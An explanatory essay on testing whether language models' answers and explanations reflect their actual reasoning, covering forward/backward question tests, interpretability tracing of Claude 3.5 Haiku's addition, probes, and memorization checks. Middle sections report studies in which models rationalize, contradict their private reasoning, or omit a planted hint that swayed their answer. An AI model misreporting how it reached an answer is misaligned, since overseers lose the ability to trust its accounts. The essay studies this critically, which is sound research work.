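The same program shows why a correct answer doesn't reveal how the model found it. The program reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a total after each digit. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the final total is 251,502. A solver could follow every step, or could notice that the totals after the first five pairs of digits are 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30. These are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 5 and 5 × 6, so the total after 501 pairs should be 501 × 502, which is 251,502.

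The shortcut also works for the question about the middle of the loop. After 250 pairs, the total is 250 × 251, or 62,750. The next digit adds 500, which gives 63,250, the correct value after 501 steps. A solver can therefore give the right value for a step without working through the earlier steps.

The record of a run shows exactly what the program did, but it can't tell us how a model reached its answer. As the paper points out, a model might follow the updates, find a formula or recognize a familiar algorithm, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

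*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* checks a model's account of a program run for contradictions. If the model writes that a variable is 3, then takes a branch that requires it to be above 10, its final output is suspicious even if correct. This check can expose some shortcuts, but a model that had found a formula for the output could still write an account with no contradictions.

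## A model's account of how it reached its answer

A tester can also ask a model how it reached its answer. A model can answer "How much did Leila give Ali?" by working out the amount again, whatever it did the first time. But an accurate account of how it got $71 has to match what happened inside the network when it produced that answer. In an introduction to its research on this subject, Anthropic asks whether a model's written steps are the ones it took, or whether it is "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

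### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a case where a model's account of its reasoning was wrong in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

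Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one inside the model, with two processes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

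The reply was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, using what amounts to a memorized addition table, but the researchers found no sign that it carried a 1 or added 3, 5 and 1.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe the school method. It learns to do sums through whatever internal changes make its answers more accurate, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

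A tester who saw only the conversation would have marked the explanation as correct, since carrying the 1 does give 95. A step question would not have revealed the mismatch either. If asked why the answer ends in 5, the model could reply that 6 + 9 = 15, which is true and close to what it did.

### How the features were traced

Individual neurons in a language model usually take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a substitute that imitates the original model using 30 million "features". Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what a feature does during addition, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another in producing the answer, leaving out features that contributed little.

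The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested such graphs by changing features in the original model. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic. It helps the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal Polymer, which the model can find by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

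This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, which no transcript could show. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The substitute also doesn't reproduce the original perfectly. The graph marks the differences as errors that nobody can interpret, which could hide a trace of carrying. One sum can show that a model's account may be wrong, but not how often such accounts are wrong.

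The same method can find steps that a model takes without writing them down. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin", although a more direct path also contributed. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had explained its original answer by writing that Dallas is in Texas, it would have been at least partly right.

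### When the answer stops changing

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its sum before explaining it, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. When a model writes its reasoning first, the steps may help produce the answer, or the model may have determined the answer before writing them.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* by interrupting models. After each sentence of the written reasoning, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, so the model had to answer at once. This produced a series of answers, starting with the one the model gave before any reasoning.

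Averaged over all their tasks, the answer of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, changed in only 32% of cases. When it did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But the tasks differed greatly. This table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer never changed, ignoring brief changes:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
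| Choosing a software tool | 98.8 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Multiple choice | 67.0 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 80.2 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics, mostly numeric answers | 23.5 | 37.5 | 14.6 |

The paper's title fits the first three tasks much better than the last. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B changed its answer about three quarters of the time. The overall average is low partly because 1,000 of the 3,500 cases involved choosing a tool, and the model hardly ever changed its answer in those. Multiple-choice answers can also stay the same by chance, since a random guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

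Datta and colleagues suggest that the text after the last change of answer may be explanation rather than computation. But some of it may be checking. Nobody can know that an answer has changed for the last time until the reasoning ends, and a check is useful even when it confirms the answer. The researchers also trained a simple detector to stop Qwen3-4B once its answer seemed settled. On the mathematics problems, cutting 1,000 tokens this way lowered accuracy by about 4%, so the model had needed some of that text.

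#### Reading answers from inside the model

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for the answer inside the model instead of interrupting it. They used small arithmetic problems, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. They gave the models three worked examples of how to write the solution, which for this problem would be B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

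The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read a value from the model's internal state at a particular point. If a probe could read the 6 before the model began to write, the model might already have had its answer.

For the example's type of problem, the best probe found the value of A in only 17.9% of cases before Qwen2.5-7B started writing. During the written reasoning, the figure rose to at least 97%. Five of the nine models tested had an early score of exactly 17.8%, which suggests that those probes had found nothing and were choosing the most common digit. The value of B, which takes only one step to find, was found early more often, in 50.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. So the models seem to have done some of the easy work while reading the problem.

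A value that a probe can read may still not affect the answer. To find out which internal states affected it, Kudo and colleagues ran the model on two problems with different answers and copied part of its internal state from the second run into the first. If that part mattered, the model would give the second problem's answer in the first run.

Copying states from the written steps often had this effect, while copying states from the problem statement rarely did. The most recent equation containing a needed value had the most influence. So Qwen2.5-7B seems to have relied on the value it found while writing, even when it had worked out B early.

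Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation, at least in their controlled setting. That seems fair for these problems, but they used only one-digit numbers, the models solved nearly all of them, and the examples had shown the models exactly which steps to write. A competition problem leaves a model much more freedom to find its answer by one method and describe another. The researchers also left open whether the model's state before writing determines which steps it writes.

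This result is consistent with the false account of 36 + 59. The probes show that the model finds 5 and then 6, but not how it gets 6 from 1 + 5. It could use a memorized table, an estimate or something else. A written solution can therefore list the right quantities in the right order without showing how the model calculated any of them.

### Private reasoning and the explanation after it

Reasoning models usually write a long stretch of reasoning, which users may not see, and then a shorter explanation that ends with the answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in eight small models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

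They first looked for cases where a change to the prompt altered the model's answer. For example, they turned an open question into a multiple-choice one, or added that most students had chosen A. GPT-4.1-mini then checked these cases for three kinds of mismatch:

- **Self-disagreement:** the private reasoning reaches one answer and the model gives another.
- **Rationalization:** the answers agree, but the explanation describes different reasoning.
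- **Withholding:** neither text admits that the change to the prompt influenced the answer.

In the two smallest models, self-disagreement occurred in more than 30% of the selected cases. In one case, the private reasoning of one of these models, Qwen3-0.6B, ended with 70, but its answer was 777. Rationalization was common in all eight models. In one example, the private reasoning includes a remark that the result isn't among the options, perhaps because of a miscalculation, but the explanation then presents A as the correct answer based on the information provided.

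These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because they cover only cases where the answer had already changed. Some of those answers would have changed by chance anyway. The instructions for judging rationalization also gave the example of a model guessing and then making the guess look carefully reasoned, which may have encouraged GPT-4.1-mini to find such cases. An explanation can also leave out false starts without being misleading, as a textbook proof does. The answer of 777 looks more like a very small model losing track than like "scheming", which is what Yang and colleagues call these behaviors.

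When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a length limit, private reasoning fell from 78% of its response to 33%, and the model became less likely to mention what had influenced it. Shorter reasoning leaves less room for such a mention, so the model wasn't necessarily hiding anything.

The comparison is also between two pieces of text, the explanation and the private reasoning. Even if they matched perfectly, the private reasoning might not match the model's underlying computation.

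### Several routes to one wrong answer

It is difficult to tell from a right answer how a model computed it, because there can be several ways to reach the same answer, as there are with Ali's $71. Wrong answers can also be ambiguous, although they seem more revealing because there should be fewer ways to reach them. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) found several routes to many of the wrong answers they studied.

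In one of their problems, Caitlin has 528 beads, half of them large and half small. Each bracelet takes 12 large beads and 24 small ones. She has 264 small beads, enough for 11 bracelets, but the student's answer is 22. The researchers kept five explanations for this:

1. The student thinks that the large beads will run out first and divides 264 by 12.
2. The student finds the correct 11 and then doubles it.
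3. The student works out both limits, 22 and 11, and picks the higher one.
4. The student divides all 528 beads by 24.
5. The student uses the small beads but divides them by 12.

To produce such explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 played a seventh-grader and wrote 12 solutions for each wrong answer, or 26,584 in all. Another model rated how realistic the solutions were. A third model, trained to continue flawed reasoning without correcting it, was given each solution without its ending and had to reach the same wrong answer.

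The realism judge gave 67.3% of the solutions its top score, but the third model recovered the wrong answer from only 42.9% of all solutions. So a solution can look like a believable mistake without clearly leading to the answer it is meant to explain. After both checks, 1,848 problems had at least one solution left, and 52.6% of these had two or more different mistakes.

These percentages are rough. On a separate test, the third model recovered only 70.2% of the wrong answers, so it probably rejected some good solutions. The filters also let through some poor ones. The second explanation for Caitlin's 22 reaches the right answer and then changes it for no reason, and the judge was supposed to reject solutions like that. The students are all simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real students take each route.

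#### Starting from the answer

The rejected solutions also show a model inventing steps to reach an answer it was given. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband adds 5, she uses 3, and 12 are left. Claude Sonnet 4 had to explain the wrong answer 4. It set up the correct equation, found that the package held 10 spoons, and then subtracted 6, a number that does not appear in the problem, to get 4.

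This invention is easy to spot, but many others read well. A model explaining its own answer has a similar task, since the answer is already in the conversation and the explanation has to end at that answer. The model may also have some access to how it reached the answer, but a plausible explanation doesn't show that it used that access.

An intermediate-step question can sometimes distinguish between the routes. If a tester asks how many bracelets the small beads are enough for, students who took the second or third route should answer 11, while those who took the fifth should answer 22. This works only if students stick to their original route.

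Language models often don't carry an earlier mistake forward, even when told to. When Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 flawed student solutions and told it to continue them without correcting anything, it gave the correct answer 70.4% of the time and the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time. A model that had answered 22 by the fifth route might therefore solve the step correctly when asked about it, and its reply of 11 would hide the original mistake. CogMath's step questions come from a reference solution, so they are even further from the model's own route.

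### Explanations that leave out a known cause

One way around the problem is to choose the cause of an answer in advance. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) did this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Before each question, the prompt included the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the added sentence raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points.

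The models then had to explain why they had chosen X. For three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations mentioned the expert as a reason. For the fourth, Qwen3-8B, 6.4% did. Anyone who relied on these explanations would nearly always have missed the expert's influence on the answers.

Eftekharizadeh argues that behavior alone can't show whether the models made up their explanations without using the real cause. The process that writes the explanation might not use the expert's opinion, or it might use it without mentioning it, for example to choose which argument to make. The text could be the same in both cases.

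Eftekharizadeh found that the usual evidence from inside a model can also mislead. One experiment copied internal states from when the model answered into the model as it explained its answer. This changed the model's next-word predictions, which could suggest that the explanation uses the original cause. But states from a prompt in which the expert favored a different option had almost the same effect, 0.189 compared with 0.194. The size of the change was therefore almost no evidence of whether the expert's choice mattered.

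In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh could identify from the models' internal states, with high accuracy, which option the expert had named. This doesn't show that the models used the information in their explanations, so Eftekharizadeh altered the part of the state that carried it. This had almost no effect in the two Qwen models. The effect was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, but fitting the same procedure to scrambled labels, which contain no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61 to 76% of it.

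A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one measure, but this could be because the real and scrambled versions changed its internal state by different amounts.

Eftekharizadeh therefore describes the link between the explanation and the original cause as "not established" rather than absent. This is right, because the explanation could draw on the cause through parts of the network that the experiments didn't test. The explanations were also limited to 48 tokens, and the Qwen models had their extended reasoning turned off, so the results may not hold for longer explanations.

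The study of 36 + 59 could go further because the researchers had traced how the model added the numbers and could compare the model's account with that method. They could see that the two disagreed without knowing which process had produced the account.

### Training models to describe their own internals

Overseeing AI systems includes investigating incidents, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out. An accurate account from the model would make these investigations easier.

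If models give inaccurate accounts because they learned to explain from other people's explanations, training them on accurate ones might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with three kinds of question:

- What kinds of text activate a certain internal feature?
- How would the output change if part of the internal state were replaced?
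- How would the answer change if part of the prompt were removed?

Researchers can answer these questions by experimenting on the model, then use the answers as references in training examples. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. On the first kind of question, a trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions matched the reference ones. The untrained model scored 40.1, and reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training examples scored 58.5.

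Li and colleagues also tested whether a model has "privileged access", meaning that it can learn to explain itself better than another model can. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same task, scored 70.3. Llama-3.1-70B, much larger than the model it described, scored 63.9 or 74.1, depending on how the researchers converted the features into a form it could use.

That conversion may explain much of the advantage. The explaining model receives the feature itself as input, so a model whose internal states have the same format can use it directly. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the original, scored 77.0, about the same as the trained copy, so having similar internals mattered more than being the same model.

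The trained copy also gave the explanations, while the original model stayed unchanged. Training changes the copy's computation, so its accurate description of the original isn't quite a description of itself. The reference answers aren't perfect either, because another automated system wrote the feature descriptions.

The question about removing part of a prompt is the most useful for detecting hidden influences. If a model could reliably predict that its answer would change without the expert's opinion, it would reveal the cause that Eftekharizadeh's models nearly always left out. A tester could check the prediction by removing the opinion and asking again.

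A model's account of how it worked out a sum is harder to check. Before researchers could train a model to report that it had estimated the size of 36 + 59 and found the last digit separately, they would have to trace how it computes many sums. The tracing method that revealed those two processes gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of prompts.

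## What agreement between the answers is evidence for

Few testers can trace a model's computation, so they usually have to judge its reasoning from its answers. Suppose a model finds that Ali has $71, recovers Leila's $100 from that total, and correctly explains why Ali received $50. The argument that it understands the problem goes like this:

1. A solver who understands the problem can answer all three questions.
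2. A solver who doesn't understand it will get at least one of them wrong.
3. The model answered all three correctly.
4. Therefore, the model understands the problem.

In CogMath, Liu and colleagues rely on the first premise when they write that a model with real understanding should be able to reason backward "without contradictions". That seems right, apart from occasional slips, but it doesn't support the conclusion by itself. A model without real understanding might also be able to do this, just as many people who don't speak French can say "bonjour".

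The conclusion depends on the second premise, which is reasonable for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept.

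Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but after defining a concept correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing an example of it. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply what it has explained. This matters less when the model also solves the problem in both directions, because solving it is a way of applying the explanation.

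### Other reasons for agreement

The model may solve each question from scratch. A person who has just worked out Ali's total might remember that the $50 was half of Leila's money, but a model that gets the backward question in a new conversation has no record of its first solution. Even within one conversation, it may keep little that it hasn't written down.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with a guessing game. A model says it has thought of a number, and the researchers ask whether it is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chances of a "yes" should add up to 100% across all the numbers, but most of the models nearly always said no. When they did say yes, they favored 7. So the models don't seem to have chosen a number. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) found that models also failed to stick to a secret choice when they had only the visible conversation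 to rely on. Giving them a private place to write it down solved the problem.

The guessing game exposes the lack of memory because it has no correct number for the model to work out again. Ali's problem has a correct answer, so a model that solves it again will give the same reply as one that recalls its earlier work. Agreement can therefore show that a model solved the problem more than once, but not that its later replies describe how it reached the first answer.

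Another possibility is that the model has memorized the problem's numbers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from 2024, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest exactly for 3.8%. On a set of problems from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none exactly.

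A model with this kind of memory could fill in a masked number without reasoning backward. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. If a tester masked the 24 and supplied the 7, a model that remembered the problem would write 24 and get the mark. The number 30 also has seven divisors greater than 1, so nothing in the backward question requires 24. (A solver who tried exponents in order would also reach 24 first.)

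This completion test can mislead. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried it on problems from AIME 2026, which is newer than any of the seven models tested. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the exact remaining text 6.2% of the time, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" remained. They never did so when given 60% or less, so Wu and colleagues' main result stands.

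The test can also miss a model's earlier exposure to a problem. Two DeepSeek models built from Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall beyond what other model families also showed. Anand suggests that such models may lose the exact wording of a problem but keep the benefit of having seen it. A model that can't recite a problem could therefore still have an advantage in filling in the blank.

The follow-up question may also be easier than the original, as CogMath's step questions often were for GPT-4. A model that misreads a problem the same way in both directions can be wrong even though its answers agree.

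### Other reasons for disagreement

Working backward can be harder even for a solver who understands everything involved. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, but most could reverse only 11 to 20 digits. People can typically repeat about seven digits but reverse only about five, even though they presumably understand the digits.

Direction still matters for some of the strongest models of 2026. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on puzzles from that year's linguistics olympiad, including one about a language called Komnzo. Models that translated Komnzo into English successfully scored about 28.5% when translating English into Komnzo. They may not have fully worked out the grammar, but recognizing a word form is also easier than producing it exactly.

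A model can do badly on these tests because of the question rather than its reasoning. GPT-3.5 did much better on backward questions when it restated them with an *x* instead of a blank. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), a model reasoned from a question to an answer and then tried to reconstruct the question from the answer. The two directions matched only 15% of the time, and the paper takes this as evidence of "fundamental failures" in reasoning. But many questions have the same answer, so a model that starts from 71 could write a valid problem about apples that doesn't match the one about Ali and Leila.

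Some questions also have faulty answer keys or marking. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked at problems that models failed despite being able to solve every step separately. For each of six models, another model reviewed these cases and attributed 22 to 29% of them to marking or formatting errors. The researchers checked 18 cases by hand and found defective reference answers in five.

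Chance can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. None of these explanations is a reason to think the model got the correct forward answer without reasoning. That conclusion fits best when a model has memorized the 71 and can't do the calculation. The clearest sign of this would be answer anchoring, which was rare in ReverseMath.

### Ability without understanding

The best defense of these tests is that it may not matter how a model reaches its answers. A model that can find Ali's total from Leila's money, Leila's money from the total, and the fraction she gave from both can use the relation between these quantities in every direction. That is useful to anyone who needs such calculations, just as a calculator is useful however it does division.

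This defense works well against the objection that the model solves each question afresh, because solving new questions is the ability in dispute. It works less well against the objection that the model has memorized answers, because a useful ability has to extend to problems the model hasn't seen. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. That score doesn't guarantee success at other tasks that require understanding.

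The strength of the evidence depends on what the tester claims. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "construct validity" for how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Agreement between forward and backward answers is good evidence that a model can solve similar problems in both directions, but weaker evidence that it can reason in general.

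*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks on such broader claims. Scores on different tests of the same ability should be related (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, forward and backward scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a model's skill at following unusual formatting instructions. Without the second check, we couldn't rule out that forward and backward scores rise together simply because newer models are better at almost everything.

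### How to measure agreement

Suppose a model answers 100 problems in both directions. It gets 90 right forward, 80 right backward and 78 right in both directions.

| | Backward right | Backward wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Forward wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The relative pass rate is 78/90, or 86.7%. This is only slightly above the overall backward score of 80%, the rate we would expect if success in one direction were unrelated to success in the other. But the model got the backward question right on only 2 of the 10 problems it failed forward, or 20%, so a correct forward answer goes with a much better chance of a correct backward answer.

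The relative pass rate can't show this by itself. With totals of 90 and 80, the number right in both directions must be between 70 and 80, so the relative pass rate is between 78% and 89%. As it rises from 78% to 89%, the backward score on problems failed forward falls from 100% to 0%.

CogMath's overall scores imply that GPT-4's relative pass rate for step questions on MATH was at least 92%. This is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems, because GPT-4 also passed the step question on at least three quarters of the problems it got wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report how often models failed to apply a concept after defining it correctly, but their results lack a similar comparison. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to show whether a correct definition made much difference.

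Strong models make this harder because they fail so few forward problems. In the example above, the 20% comes from only ten problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. DeepSeek-R1's forward score of 98.2% would leave only about 90 failures among the 5,000 MATH test problems. Testers may need harder problems to get enough failures for comparison. They also need to report the uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

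#### Easy and hard problems

The gap between 86.7% and 20% doesn't show that the two answers depend on the same reasoning. Suppose 75 of the 100 problems are so easy that the model always gets them right in both directions. On each of the other 25, it has a 60% chance of being right forward and an independent 20% chance of being right backward. On average, it will get 15 of these right forward, 5 backward and 3 in both directions. Adding the 75 easy problems gives 90, 80 and 78, the numbers in the table, even though the two answers to each hard problem are independent.

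Comparing problems of similar difficulty would show this. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao and colleagues sensibly estimate how hard a reversed problem is for one family of models by using the results of the other families. Otherwise, a family's own mistakes would make the problems it failed look harder.

Multiplying two scores can also give a baseline for a longer problem that combines two questions. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined pairs of GSM8K questions, using the answer to one as a number in the next. If a model is right on 90% of the first questions and 80% of the second questions, it should solve about 72% of the pairs. Most models did worse than their baselines. The paper attributes the gap to distraction from the extra text and poor reasoning on the second question, and rules out leaked test problems as the cause.

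### Asking more than once

A model's answers vary between attempts, so one right answer and one wrong answer may mean very little. For example, Wang and colleagues selected 35 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times in a row. With no help, the model then solved 16 of them, nearly half, at least once in eight new attempts.

Asking the original question again would provide the baseline that CogMath and ReverseMath lack. If a model again solves 95% of the problems it solved the first time, but only 87% of their backward versions, reversing the question seems to have lowered its accuracy by about eight percentage points.

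When a model gets several attempts at a problem, the result also depends on how many must succeed. Requiring all of them to succeed makes good models look unreliable, as CogMath's all-nine rule does, while weak models look capable if one success is enough. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

ReverseMath takes the majority of ten responses, which is a reasonable compromise but hides close cases. A model that answers the forward question correctly six times and the backward question correctly four times counts as having failed the reversal, although both results could easily come from a 50% chance of answering correctly. Ten correct forward answers and no correct backward answers would be much clearer evidence of failure. Reporting the number of correct responses for each problem would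 let readers distinguish these cases.

### Controls for other explanations

Bean and colleagues recommend that testers "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", in part by separately testing the other skills a task requires. Alazraki and colleagues did something similar by adding distracting numbers to their sub-questions. Several controls can do the same for backward and step questions.

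#### The same equation in a new forward problem

To recover Leila's money, a solver has to calculate 2(71 − 21). A forward problem can require the same calculation. For example, Mia has 71 stickers and loses 21, and then her aunt doubles what she has left. How many does she have now? If a model solves this problem but can't recover Leila's $100, it can do the arithmetic, so its trouble must be in working out which arithmetic to do. If it fails both problems, difficulty with the arithmetic may fully explain both failures. Neither CogMath nor ReverseMath includes this comparison.

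*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) tries to separate the same two causes with artificial data. Some calculations are much easier in one direction. For example, multiplying 37 by 41 is easier than factoring 1,517. The researchers therefore built pairs of forward and inverse tasks and controlled how much harder the inverse was, so they could measure any further weakness in the model separately.

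The control problem should also be new. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers so that models couldn't have memorized them. Qwen2.5's accuracy on these expressions fell steadily as the number of steps rose, as one would expect if it was calculating and sometimes made mistakes.

#### A changed answer

A tester can detect a memorized number by changing the answer supplied in the backward question. If Ali now has $81, Leila must have had $120, because half of 120 is 60 and 21 + 60 = 81. A model that replies $120 must have used the new total somehow, while one that replies $100 may be recalling the original problem.

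CogMath changes the numbers only in its forward questions, but its results suggest that this control is worth trying. On MATH, all three models in the table below did worse on forward questions with new numbers than on backward questions with the original numbers.

| Model | Forward (%) | Forward, new numbers (%) | Backward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 63.2 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 | 55.6 |
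| Gemini-1.5 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 69.6 |

A model might do better on backward questions than on questions with new numbers because it memorized the original numbers, which would help only with the backward questions. Being given the answer to a hard problem could also explain the difference. New numbers can also make a competition problem messier, and GPT-4 wrote the answer key for those versions, so the key may contain errors. Backward questions with changed answers would separate the effect of memorization from the effect of being given the answer.

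#### Step questions that don't give away the value

Wang and colleagues used sub-questions like "How much did Leila give Ali?", which don't reveal the step's value. GPT-5.4 divided each solution into steps that make sense on their own, and the researchers filtered out questions that revealed answers. They also left out the last step, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem.

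This rules out copying the value from the question, but a model that passes can still fail the full problem. Each model could solve every step separately but not the full problem on 33 to 48% of the 354 problems, even when given an outline of the steps and all their answers. Excluding the cases flagged as errors left 24 to 37%. These rates apply only to this set, because the researchers chose problems on which an earlier model had shown the same pattern.

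In one case, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still failed the full problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it six times out of eight, so the problem was solvable. Such complete failures may be uncommon. The researchers had labeled 18 problems as genuine failures to combine the steps, based on another model's results. Given the step answers, Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them at least once.

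#### With and without the earlier work in view

If a backward question comes after the model's forward solution in the same conversation, the model can look up Leila's $100 in its own work. Asking the question in a new conversation prevents this. Comparing the two versions shows how much the agreement depends on the earlier text.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, sometimes received advice, and then answered again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". It never changed its answer when it could see its first choice and received no advice.

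Part of a model's consistency can come from sticking to what is already in the prompt. The condition with the choice hidden and no advice is a useful baseline, because any changes in the answer there come from random variation or small differences in the prompt.

#### Changing a step

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a written step is to change that step. A tester could replace "half of $100 is $50" with "half of $100 is $40" in the model's solution and see whether the total falls to $61. If it stays at $71, the model has ignored the step or corrected it.

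Wang and colleagues did something similar by giving a model wrong answers to the steps. They used a version of Qwen3-8B-Base with additional training on steps and allowed it eight attempts at each problem.

| Help given | Problems solved, out of 354 |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Outline from another problem | 78 |
| General advice to break the problem down | 96 |
| Correct outline | 123 |
| Correct outline, wrong step answers | 119 |
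| Correct outline, correct step answers | 140 |

The correct outline helped, while the wrong outline and the general advice didn't, so the benefit didn't come just from a longer prompt. Wrong step answers did almost no harm compared with the outline alone. But those answers came from other problems, so they may have been easy to detect as irrelevant. A plausible mistake, such as $40 instead of $50, would be a better test.

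Any edit to the text might change the answer, even if the mathematics stays the same, so Eftekharizadeh counts only the part of an effect that exceeds a matched control. Here, the control could be a rewording of the same step that keeps the $50. If the rewording changes the final answer in 10% of attempts and the switch to $40 changes it in 60%, only the extra 50 percentage points are evidence that the model used the number.
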